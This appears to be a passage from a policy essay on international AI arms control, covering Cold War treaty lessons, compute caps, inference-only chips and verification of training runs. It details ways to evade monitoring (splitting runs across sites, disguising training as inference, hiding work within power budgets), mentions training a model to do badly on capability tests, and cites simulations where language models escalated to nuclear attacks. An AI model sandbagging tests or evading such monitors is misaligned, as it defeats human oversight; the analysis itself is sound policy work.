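The terms of the Cold War treaties support this. START I cut the most valuable weapons in either arsenal, but a country with 6,000 long-range warheads can still destroy any enemy. The ABM Treaty gave up defences that might not have worked. No treaty required either superpower to give up its ability to retaliate, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its hope of acquiring that ability. If superintelligence offered a decisive advantage, it would be among the most valuable weapons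 ever, and an AI treaty would have to forbid what each side most wanted.

American planners thought biological weapons were of little military use, but Soviet planners evidently disagreed. An agreement that requires one side to give up nothing it values can still be very tempting for the other to break. Lamberth and Scharre list the ban on biological weapons among the successful absolute bans. This is reasonable if success means that armies have not used the weapons in war, but much less so if it means that governments stopped making them.

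The feasibility conditions also do well, and three of them explain failures that the monitoring trade-off misses:

- Clarity. The ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters in 1915 without technically breaking it. SALT I left a similar gap between launchers and warheads. Even the ABM Treaty became unclear once technology moved on. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which also offered to share missile defences with Moscow, claimed that the treaty permitted tests of new kinds of defence in space.
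- Ability to comply. Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German crews hit central London by mistake in August 1940 and each side retaliated. The nuclear treaties limited what states built in peacetime, which governments control much better than what pilots do at night.
- The number of countries. Most of the nuclear treaties needed only two signatures. France and China could ignore the limited test ban because it did not bind them, and American officials now refuse to accept limits that leave China out.

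Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status matters less than reciprocity, the expectation that a rival will answer a violation in kind. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. New START's legal force did not keep its inspections going, but its numerical limits lasted several years longer because each government still expected the other to observe them.

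### Did the treaties restrain the race?

Some analysts doubt that any of this did much good. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails when it is most needed, because states hostile enough to need limits cannot agree on important ones. States friendly enough to agree have little need of limits, so in this view a treaty mostly records what both sides were going to do anyway. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, adds that the US government becomes so attached to the process that it hesitates to act on violations and keeps its own promises long after an opponent has stopped. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that having two nuclear rivals makes matters worse, because the forces that deter one may not be enough to deter the other.

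SALT I is good evidence for the sceptics. The United States had stopped adding launchers in the late 1960s and was concentrating on multiple warheads, so the freeze on launchers constrained it little. The Soviet Union was building launchers quickly and had to stop. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) helps to explain this by distinguishing three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage. He argues that policymakers usually pursue several at once, and that Nixon did so with the ABM Treaty. A government can sincerely want a more stable balance and also try to limit the weapons in which its rival is ahead. Such a treaty shifts the arms race from the weapons it limits to others.

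The INF Treaty is much harder to dismiss as a record of what both sides already planned. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, many of them modern, and the treaty eliminated the whole category. Sceptics can reply that Gorbachev wanted to end the confrontation anyway, and that in autumn 1991 he and President George H. W. Bush withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections. So better relations can bring large cuts by themselves. But goodwill can fade, and the START I inspections, which ran from 1995 to 2009, let each side keep checking the other's forces after much of that goodwill had gone.

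Gray's claim about timing is too strong. An analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on the limited test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow weeks after ordering the mining of harbours in North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The complaint that Washington ignores violations is partly right about biological weapons, but Washington publicly accused Moscow of a violation over the Krasnoyarsk radar and kept raising it under two presidents until Moscow conceded in 1989.

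The treaties can also do more than record what both sides want. In an assurance game, two governments can want the same limit and still race because neither knows that the other wants it. A treaty that writes the limit down and lets each side check compliance may then prevent the race. Such a treaty would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma, which the Soviet biological programme resembles. The ABM Treaty looks more like an assurance game.

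Coe and Vaynman are unimpressed by the overall record, noting that the superpowers signed relatively few agreements and still ran what the pair call the most expensive and most dangerous arms race in history. The end of New START, the last of those agreements, may show how much it limited the two arsenals. Russia and the United States both have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now. If the treaty only recorded existing plans, the deployed arsenals should stay close to their present size. Growth would suggest that the treaty had been limiting them, although this will be hard to interpret because any American increase may be a response to China.

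## What could an AI treaty limit?

SALT I limited missile launchers because satellites could count them, and both superpowers then put more warheads on each missile. Anyone drafting an AI treaty must also choose what to limit. The options include particular military uses, the compute used to train a model, the capabilities a finished model shows in tests, and chip production. Some researchers want to ban superintelligence outright.

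### Nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

The narrowest proposal would keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden, then the American president, and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control that decision. Their statement binds neither country, and they gave up little by making it, because no leader is eager to hand that power to a machine. It also allows AI to do much of the work that comes before a launch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme that uses AI to sort battlefield information for commanders. One of the programme's priorities is to bring in nuclear command and control. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning may depend heavily on which information the software puts first.

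Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2024 experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival nations. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. Simulated crises are weak evidence about real command systems, but these results are a reason to want a rule that covers AI advice as well as the final order.

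Governments have spent more than a decade discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already restrict landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates such a weapon may not know precisely what it will hit, when or where. Some of these weapons don't use AI, and many military drones are not autonomous because a human operator chooses the target.

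A Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems worked from 2024 to 2026 on the elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) defines these weapons by function, as combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, but left open whether the rules should be legally binding.

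When the convention's review conference took up this work in November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate rules limiting machines' ability to kill without human control. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. On 21 November they agreed only to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) notes, and in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

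The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has proposed some of the clearest limits. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Armies could obey such a rule, but outsiders would struggle to check whether they did. The same drone can wait for a human's approval or attack without it, depending on its software, and public information often doesn't show how much a human was involved in a strike. Autonomy is also very valuable to an army whose radio links are jammed, so this is a hard case by both of Lamberth and Scharre's tests. The willing countries could negotiate outside the convention, as others did over landmines in the 1990s. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would do little about their arms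 race.

### Why models are harder to count than missiles

Rules about weapons would not limit the race to build general models. Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026) that no treaty can limit that race. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that diplomats can count and cap. In a single day, one model might prepare a lawyer's brief, compose phishing emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would find the same inventory whichever task it was doing. A note at the end of the article says that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section with this argument, working from a conversation with one of the authors.

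Copying adds to the problem by making a limit on the number of models almost meaningless. A state that destroyed a missile under the INF Treaty needed a factory to replace it, but one that deleted a model in front of inspectors could keep the weights on a disk in another city and make a thousand more copies in an afternoon.

The technology is also mostly civilian. Fujimoto and Benz, following an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are leading that of AI. Inspectors would have to inspect firms with commercial secrets to protect, and any limit would affect products that millions of people use. AI also changes so quickly that a treaty's definitions could be out of date by the time negotiators agreed on them.

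The usual reply is that governments can count the hardware. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, at a data centre larger than Central Park. That many chips leave a long paper trail, because companies record their manufacture, sale and tax write-offs. Martin and Kelly (2026) likewise maintain in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

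Dodge and Hochberg argue that computing time, weights, talent and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. Yet they want Washington to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and access to cloud computing, and enforcing that would require tracking chips. Their case that the present controls leak badly is stronger. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. A government can therefore lose track of chips in individual shipments or fail to notice a rival renting them. How much that matters depends on how many chips a cheater needs.

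### Training compute, and why a cap ages

A cap on training compute would ban training a model with more than a set number of operations. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes compute thresholds among the tools a halt might need. A cap is attractive because compute can be calculated from things an outsider might observe, such as how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. If each of Astra's 100,000 chips did 10^15 useful operations a second for five months, or about 13 million seconds, together they would do about 1.3 × 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but crossing it brings extra duties rather than a ban.

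A fixed cap on training compute becomes less restrictive over time because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a cap that starts at *C* must fall to *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years to keep the same limit on capability. The table starts with a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
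|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

A treaty that kept its cap at 10^25 FLOP would allow better models every year. After three years at the threefold rate, a developer just under the cap could build a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP when the treaty was signed. At the sixfold rate, the equivalent would be 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the rough figure for Astra.

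Nobody knows the rate precisely. The best-known estimate, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2024, is that the compute needed halves about every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The plausible range is five to fourteen months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Some later estimates are tenfold a year or more, partly because they measure how little compute a latecomer needs to match an existing model. At tenfold a year, the cap would have to drop to 10^22 in three years. Negotiators might never agree on the right figure, since the most efficient methods are trade secrets.

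Lowering the cap on schedule would force inspectors who began by watching a few enormous data centres to watch universities and ordinary companies as well, and these would object much more loudly. On the same assumption about chip speed, 64 chips could carry out 4.6 × 10^22 operations in about eight days.

Developers can also improve a model without a larger training run. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that rules based on the scale of initial training miss what a model gains from "reasoning", which means spending more compute on each answer. He thought that gains from initial training might be running out. Astra suggests that developers still find huge training runs worthwhile, but his warning about the rules applies either way. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* separates limits on training, on inference and on post-training,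 which is further training after the initial run. It notes that if dangerous models already exist, limits on training matter less and limits on inference matter more.

### Measured capabilities

A limit on capabilities would not become outdated in this way, because it would apply to what a model can do, no matter how little compute went into it. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a version for companies. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who pause as well. They resume only when adequate precautions are in place. Governments could put the same trigger into a treaty.

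Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, suggest a trigger for slowing an intelligence explosion. Governments would decide in advance how much automation of AI research is too dangerous. Once a company passed that point, it would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the downsides, and mainly want the United States to prepare the option.

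A treaty could also limit risk itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for slowing American developers, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the most ambitious of them, a maximum risk that independent assessors would enforce. The example limit is a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11 per cent, and three such companies would together run a risk of about 30 per cent if their risks were independent. A treaty would need a far lower limit, but no assessor can reliably tell a monthly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

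Measurement is the weak point of all these proposals. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Fujimoto and Benz draw a comparison with the INF Treaty, whose inspectors could identify a banned missile by the neutrons it gave off. AI researchers have no comparable way to detect a model's harmful behaviour in advance, and methods for examining its internal workings are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between experts, let alone governments.

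Testing also comes too late to prevent a forbidden capability, because evaluators can test a model only after it has been trained. A government that wanted to keep such a model could train it to do badly on the tests.

### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a treaty to limit which AI chips are made. Under this "hardwired pause", the world would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Three of the researchers, the philosopher Wesley Holliday, the economist Barry Eichengreen and Fithian, summarise the plan in a Mint op-ed, *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They think the pause could last a decade or more.

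The AI Futures Project has suggested a simpler way to pause, which is to make companies use all their compute for inference. On ordinary chips, though, a company could switch back to training at any time, so its rivals would have to keep monitoring how it used them. Inference-only chips would make cheating harder even without monitoring. The idea resembles the Acheson-Lilienthal report's proposed ban on national enrichment plants, because a factory producing training chips would be a violation whatever purpose its owner claimed.

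A chip that trains a model must calculate outputs, repeatedly work out how each weight contributed to the error, and exchange results with thousands of other chips. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires. Engineers could also make it run only approved models. The most restrictive design would build one approved model's weights into the circuits, so that they couldn't be changed. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because companies replace their models so often, a drawback that a pause would remove.

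The plan would stop humans and AI systems from training new frontier models. This would prevent the form of self-improvement in which one model trains its successor. People could keep using approved models, and companies could build unlimited new inference capacity. The plan also allows internationally governed "scientific preserves" for some training-capable chips.

The pause would not make existing models safer, and it might lead to many more of them being run. Armies and hackers could keep using them. AI systems could also still improve themselves in other ways, such as through better software around a fixed model.

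Holliday and Fithian assume an assurance game, in which the United States and China both want a pause provided each can be confident that the other is pausing. They also rely on the supply chain having very few suppliers. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. China cannot yet make such machines, but it has a chokepoint of its own because it is by far the largest of the few countries that refine rare earths. Fithian concedes that either power could probably build a complete supply chain openly, but not easily in secret.

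Existing chips are a harder problem because governments would have to find and register the vast majority of them, confirm that they were not training new models, and phase them out as replacements arrived. The tools for this are still in development. Fithian is reassured that serious cheating would have to be done on a large scale, noting that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Chips designed for inference already exist. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), Google's first AI chip, announced in 2016, delivered 30 times as much inference per watt as the graphics chips of the day, and the company built its first training supercomputer only with the next version. But a determined government might still be able to train models on an efficient inference chip. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes recent products from Nvidia, AMD and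 others that split inference into two stages. A general-purpose processor, of a kind that can also train models, handles the prompt, and a specialised chip produces the answer. A treaty would require a substitute for that processor, and the substitute would have to be fast at much of the arithmetic that training uses.

Gains in training efficiency also limit how long the pause could last, as the op-ed acknowledges. Suppose a dangerous system would take 100 times as much compute as Astra, or 10 million chips for the same few months. If efficiency tripled every year, 41,000 chips would be enough after five years and about 170 after ten. A pause should slow that progress, since much of the research behind it requires large experiments, but nobody can say by how much. The pause would therefore require getting rid of the old chips, because a few hundred left in a warehouse might eventually be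 enough to train a dangerous system.

*AI Breakout Time*, a post on LessWrong, proposes limits on AI hardware based on the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. That deal capped Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that producing material for a bomb would take about a year. The post attributes the deal's collapse largely to politics rather than its design. A limit of this kind is meant to give other states time to react if one breaks out. With AI, each improvement in efficiency would shorten that time unless the limit on hardware fell too.

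### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Superintelligence is the hardest of these to define in a treaty, because no one has built it and there is no agreed test for whether a project is close to doing so. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects a premature superintelligence to cause human extinction, published a full draft agreement. It deals with this problem by prohibiting the steps they think lead to superintelligence.

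Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the rough figure for Astra, and would monitor runs above 10^22. Owners would have to keep all but small clusters of AI chips in facilities the coalition could inspect. Like the hardwired pause, the agreement would let people keep using existing AI. It would apply to chips companies already have, so it could start sooner, but inspectors would have to keep checking what those chips were doing. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, instead of ending after ten years, and neither side knows how long that would take.

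The draft goes further than the hardwired pause by also banning research. More efficient training methods would make a compute cap less effective over time, so the draft would prohibit work on them, along with other research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. If the ban worked, the cap would stay useful for much longer. But a few people with modest computers can do some of this research, and much of it looks like ordinary computer science. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for years, and hiding a few dozen mathematicians would be far easier.

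## Could each side check that the other complied?

A forbidden training run is easier to detect than a few dozen mathematicians doing forbidden research in private, because it takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and usually several months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Each side must check that the other has described its declared computing accurately and has no large-scale computing that it hasn't declared.

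Inspectors would have to find the large data centres, account for the chips, learn what they are doing, and look for anything the other side did not declare. Some methods, such as site visits, are ready now, but others exist only as designs or laboratory tests.

### Finding the data centres

Larger training runs are more visible. Suppose a treaty forbids runs of 10^26 operations (FLOP) or more. Analysts often measure computing power in H100s, a common Nvidia chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so in training an H100 might manage 40 per cent of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it would do about 3.5 × 10^21 operations, so a run of 10^26 would need about 29,000 H100s. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts. The table gives the same arithmetic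 for other sizes.

| Run finished in 100 days (arithmetic) | H100-class chips | Power | Would the site stand out from space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 400 MW | Yes |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 40 MW | Yes, unless someone disguised it well |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | Probably not |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | No |

The last column relies on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which estimates that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts. These sites are recognisable mostly by their cooling equipment. A site of that size needs tall cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual on a fairly small building. A one-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts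 in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The test was small and used public images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Satellites cannot show whether a data centre is training a model or running one for customers, so they are mainly useful for deciding where to inspect. Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw roughly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A constant load of 40 megawatts stands out, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar loads. But inspectors need the electricity company's cooperation, which a cheating government could prevent, and a site with its own generators may not appear in the records.

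A cheater could also use fewer chips for longer. About 7,000 H100s would draw just under 10 megawatts and finish the 10^26 run in about 410 days. Newer chips would shrink the site without lengthening the run. If a chip did 2.5 times as much work as an H100 for 1.5 times the power, the 100-day run would need about 12,000 chips and 24 megawatts. Better training methods matter even more. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP when the treaty began would take 10^25 about two years later. Satellites that can find the original site would probably miss the smaller one.

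The chips don't have to be in one building either. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a large training run. Six such sites could do the 10^26 run, each drawing about 7 megawatts. Slow connections between them would waste some of the chips' time, but researchers are getting better at reducing that waste. Companies have little reason to split up their chips this way today, but a treaty would give cheaters a reason to do so. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings.

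### Accounting for the chips

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory. Inspectors at a small number of factories could record each chip and follow it through testing and shipping to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work technically for some years, since nobody can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips.

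The records would have to be extremely accurate, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If inspectors lost track of one in a thousand, about 20,000 would be missing. If these were all H100s, they could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in less than five months.

At a registered site, inspectors could count the chips, check serial numbers and install cameras to check that no chips were removed. The 29,000 chips in the example would fill about 3,600 eight-chip servers, which a small team could count in a few days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, but says they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The example run lasts 100 days, so a team that visited every six months could miss it entirely.

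A chip could also report its own location. Several servers in known places would each send it a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but if its owner extracted the key, another device could reply from the registered site while the chip worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think this method would probably need chips with better protection against tampering, but it would spare governments many visits from foreign inspectors.

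### Learning what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one. To show that it hasn't trained a forbidden model, an operator could log every job and demonstrate that those jobs left too few chip-hours to train one. Inspectors would then have to check that the log is accurate.

One way to check a training run is to repeat parts of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and gives inspectors a hash of each copy, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors later choose stretches of the run at random, load the saved weights and data, and see whether the same computation produces the next saved copy. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar procedure for customers who want to check the work of a commercial AI provider. That procedure allows for small differences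 because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

Random selection means that only a small part of the work has to be repeated. If one stretch in a hundred is false, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But repeating the work requires the code, the data and the weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. It would have to be done in a computing centre that both governments trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need ways to detect data and code designed to fool a partial re-run.

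Network taps could record the traffic among the chips in a training run so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. The device would store hashes of everything that passes. An auditor could later ask for the original data, and the operator could not substitute something else without producing a different hash. The design uses passive parts to split the light in optical cables, so neither government has to trust a processor that the other might have altered. It wouldn't stop a secret training run, but it would make it very hard for the operator to get the resulting model out through the cables.

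Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about a simpler method, restricting how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely among themselves but have only a slow connection to anything else. Answering questions requires little outside traffic, since 100,000 words a second come to less than a megabyte. Training a model across several groups requires far more, because the chips must share corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set of corrections takes about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. Compressing the corrections would weaken the limit, so inspectors would have to review it regularly.

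Security features inside the chips could reveal the most. Some chips can already prove to a cloud customer that they are running approved software, and future ones could keep records of their work for inspectors. But Chinese officials would suspect a hidden back door in an American chip, and American officials would worry that its Chinese owner had tampered with it. Baker and colleagues say that inspectors may have to replace insecure chips. Another option is to put a secure processor beside each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing hardware.

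Verifying a limit on capabilities would also require checking that the model tested was the one the developer actually used. Secure hardware could run a test that both sides had approved without revealing either side's secrets to the other, but it would not make the test better at finding dangerous capabilities.

### Is anything hidden?

All of these methods except the search for data centres start with chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. They report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, but around a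 million might remain unaccounted for.

A million chips would be enough for more than 30 runs of the example's size at once. They are presumably not all in one country, and most of their owners are probably ordinary businesses. Still, with so many chips, both sides would have to declare their existing stocks when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a well-hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

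People may reveal violations that satellites miss, because a secret project needs engineers, builders, suppliers and managers, any of whom might talk. The last three of Baker and colleagues' six layers therefore concern people: protection and rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. If 200 people knew about a violation and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, there would be about an 87 per cent chance that at least one would. But people who work under the same threats do not decide independently. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely secret for years despite its huge staff.

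The following table covers the six layers and the main methods that support them.

| Method | What it could detect | Access it needs | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Data centres above about 10 MW | None | Exists |
| Electricity records | Large, constant loads | Help from electricity companies | Exists |
| Chip tracking | Missing or unregistered chips | Factories and sales records | Possible now, but no full system exists |
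| Site inspections | Missing chips and undeclared equipment | Entry to data centres | Exists |
| Limits on outside connections | Prevents known chips from joining a large run | Entry and control of cables | Needs modest development |
| Layer 1: on-chip security | Location and use of each chip | Chips that both sides trust | Basic versions exist, but states could probably defeat them |
| Layer 2: network taps | Undeclared jobs and data leaving the site | The site's cables | Needs development |
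| Layer 3: power sensors and re-running | Disguised training and false logs | Power supply, and a secure place to use code and data | Early tests |
| Layer 4: whistleblowers | False declarations and hidden sites | Safe ways for staff to report | Exists, with unknown effectiveness |
| Layer 5: interviews | The same | Staff whom inspectors can question | Exists, with unknown effectiveness |
| Layer 6: national intelligence | The same | None that the other side grants | Exists, with unknown effectiveness |
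| An AI inspector that both sides trust | Complicated facts about a model, without exposing its secrets | Models, code and data | Speculative |

Existing methods mostly detect large buildings or depend on people, while methods that could show exactly what a chip is doing need more work. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. Governments that urgently wanted a treaty could therefore start with inspectors living at the data centres. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* similarly argues that inspectors working alongside laboratory staff could make it extremely hard to conduct an unapproved run unnoticed. That is plausible at sites the inspectors know about, but inspectors would help less with hidden chips, and each government would have to accept a great deal of foreign access.

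### What engineers tested in 2026

Several groups began testing the technical layers in 2026. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They took 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran seventeen language models, or did other work. A program could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it. Training stands out mainly because each step ends with an update to the weights, which makes the current dip, and inference has no such update.

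Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Their program caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of them, without examples of the disguise being tested. It caught only 48 to 88 per cent of cases for the fourth until they added a rule that looked for the brief dip. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even with a successful one, an operator would need 40,000 to 94,000 H100s to finish the example run on time.

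Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor, but his program learned to recognize permitted work rather than training runs. It raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. In a test, it caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden among permitted inference, usually within about three seconds.

The program had two weaknesses. It raised constant alarms if the recordings of permitted work left something out, though inspectors would at least notice that. It could also accept later training as normal, and raise no alarm, if the operator had secretly trained a model while inspectors made the recordings. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and occasionally run some training themselves to test the alarm. Even that might not reveal every fault, because a program that detects undisguised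 training can still miss a disguised run.

These were small tests. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, far smaller than a frontier model, and his disguises did not adapt to the program. He recorded one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, and the chip was idle for most of that time. At that rate, 29,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run should set off thousands of sensors together, but nobody has tested this on a full data centre.

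Measuring the amount of computing is harder than identifying its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that an operation can cost more or less energy depending on the numbers involved, their format and the chip's voltage. An operator can do the declared work cheaply, claim that it was expensive, and use the spare energy for something else. If energy is the only constraint, the largest amount of hidden work is

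*H* = ((*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *D* + *E*) / *c*

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest energy that each might plausibly use. *E* is the uncertainty about cooling, idle power and other overheads, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation could use. In an invented example, an operator declares 100 operations that could each use between 1 and 1.3 joules, a hidden operation uses 0.6 joules, and the overheads are known exactly. The operator could then hide 50 operations. If inspectors can re-run the declared work and narrow the range to between 1 and 1.03 joules, the operator can hide only five.

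Hidden work has to fit within both the energy available and the chips' spare time. Kimpson and colleagues accounted for both when they tested their method on A100s, the H100's predecessor. They found that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's capacity from a perfect power meter. In the worst case, they could not rule out 116 per cent, because some number formats let a chip do more operations than its declared capacity. Re-running the declared work under the strictest conditions reduced the limit to 5.9 per cent.

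This result makes power meters look much weaker as a way to enforce a cap. At full speed, the 29,000 H100s in the example could do 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the A100 results applied to them, 41 per cent of those operations could be hidden. That is about 10^26, enough for the entire forbidden run. Even 5.9 per cent would be 1.5 × 10^25. Not all hidden operations would be equally useful for training, and the sensors that recognise training might still raise an alarm. But an inspector with only a power meter could not rely on total electricity use to check whether the cap had been kept.

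Larger tests are under way. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. It also says that another company, Lucid Computing, is operating racks of H100s on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes both its failures and its successes. Amodo has a commercial interest in the field and gives no results for either project. It also reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support such work. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya, one of the network-tap designers, calls verification an "orphaned problem" that many influential people have noticed but not organised themselves to solve.

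### Daley's three warnings

Better sensors would not necessarily produce a treaty. Daley considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping what they build. This would give each warning of the other's progress. But a country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to reveal even this much.

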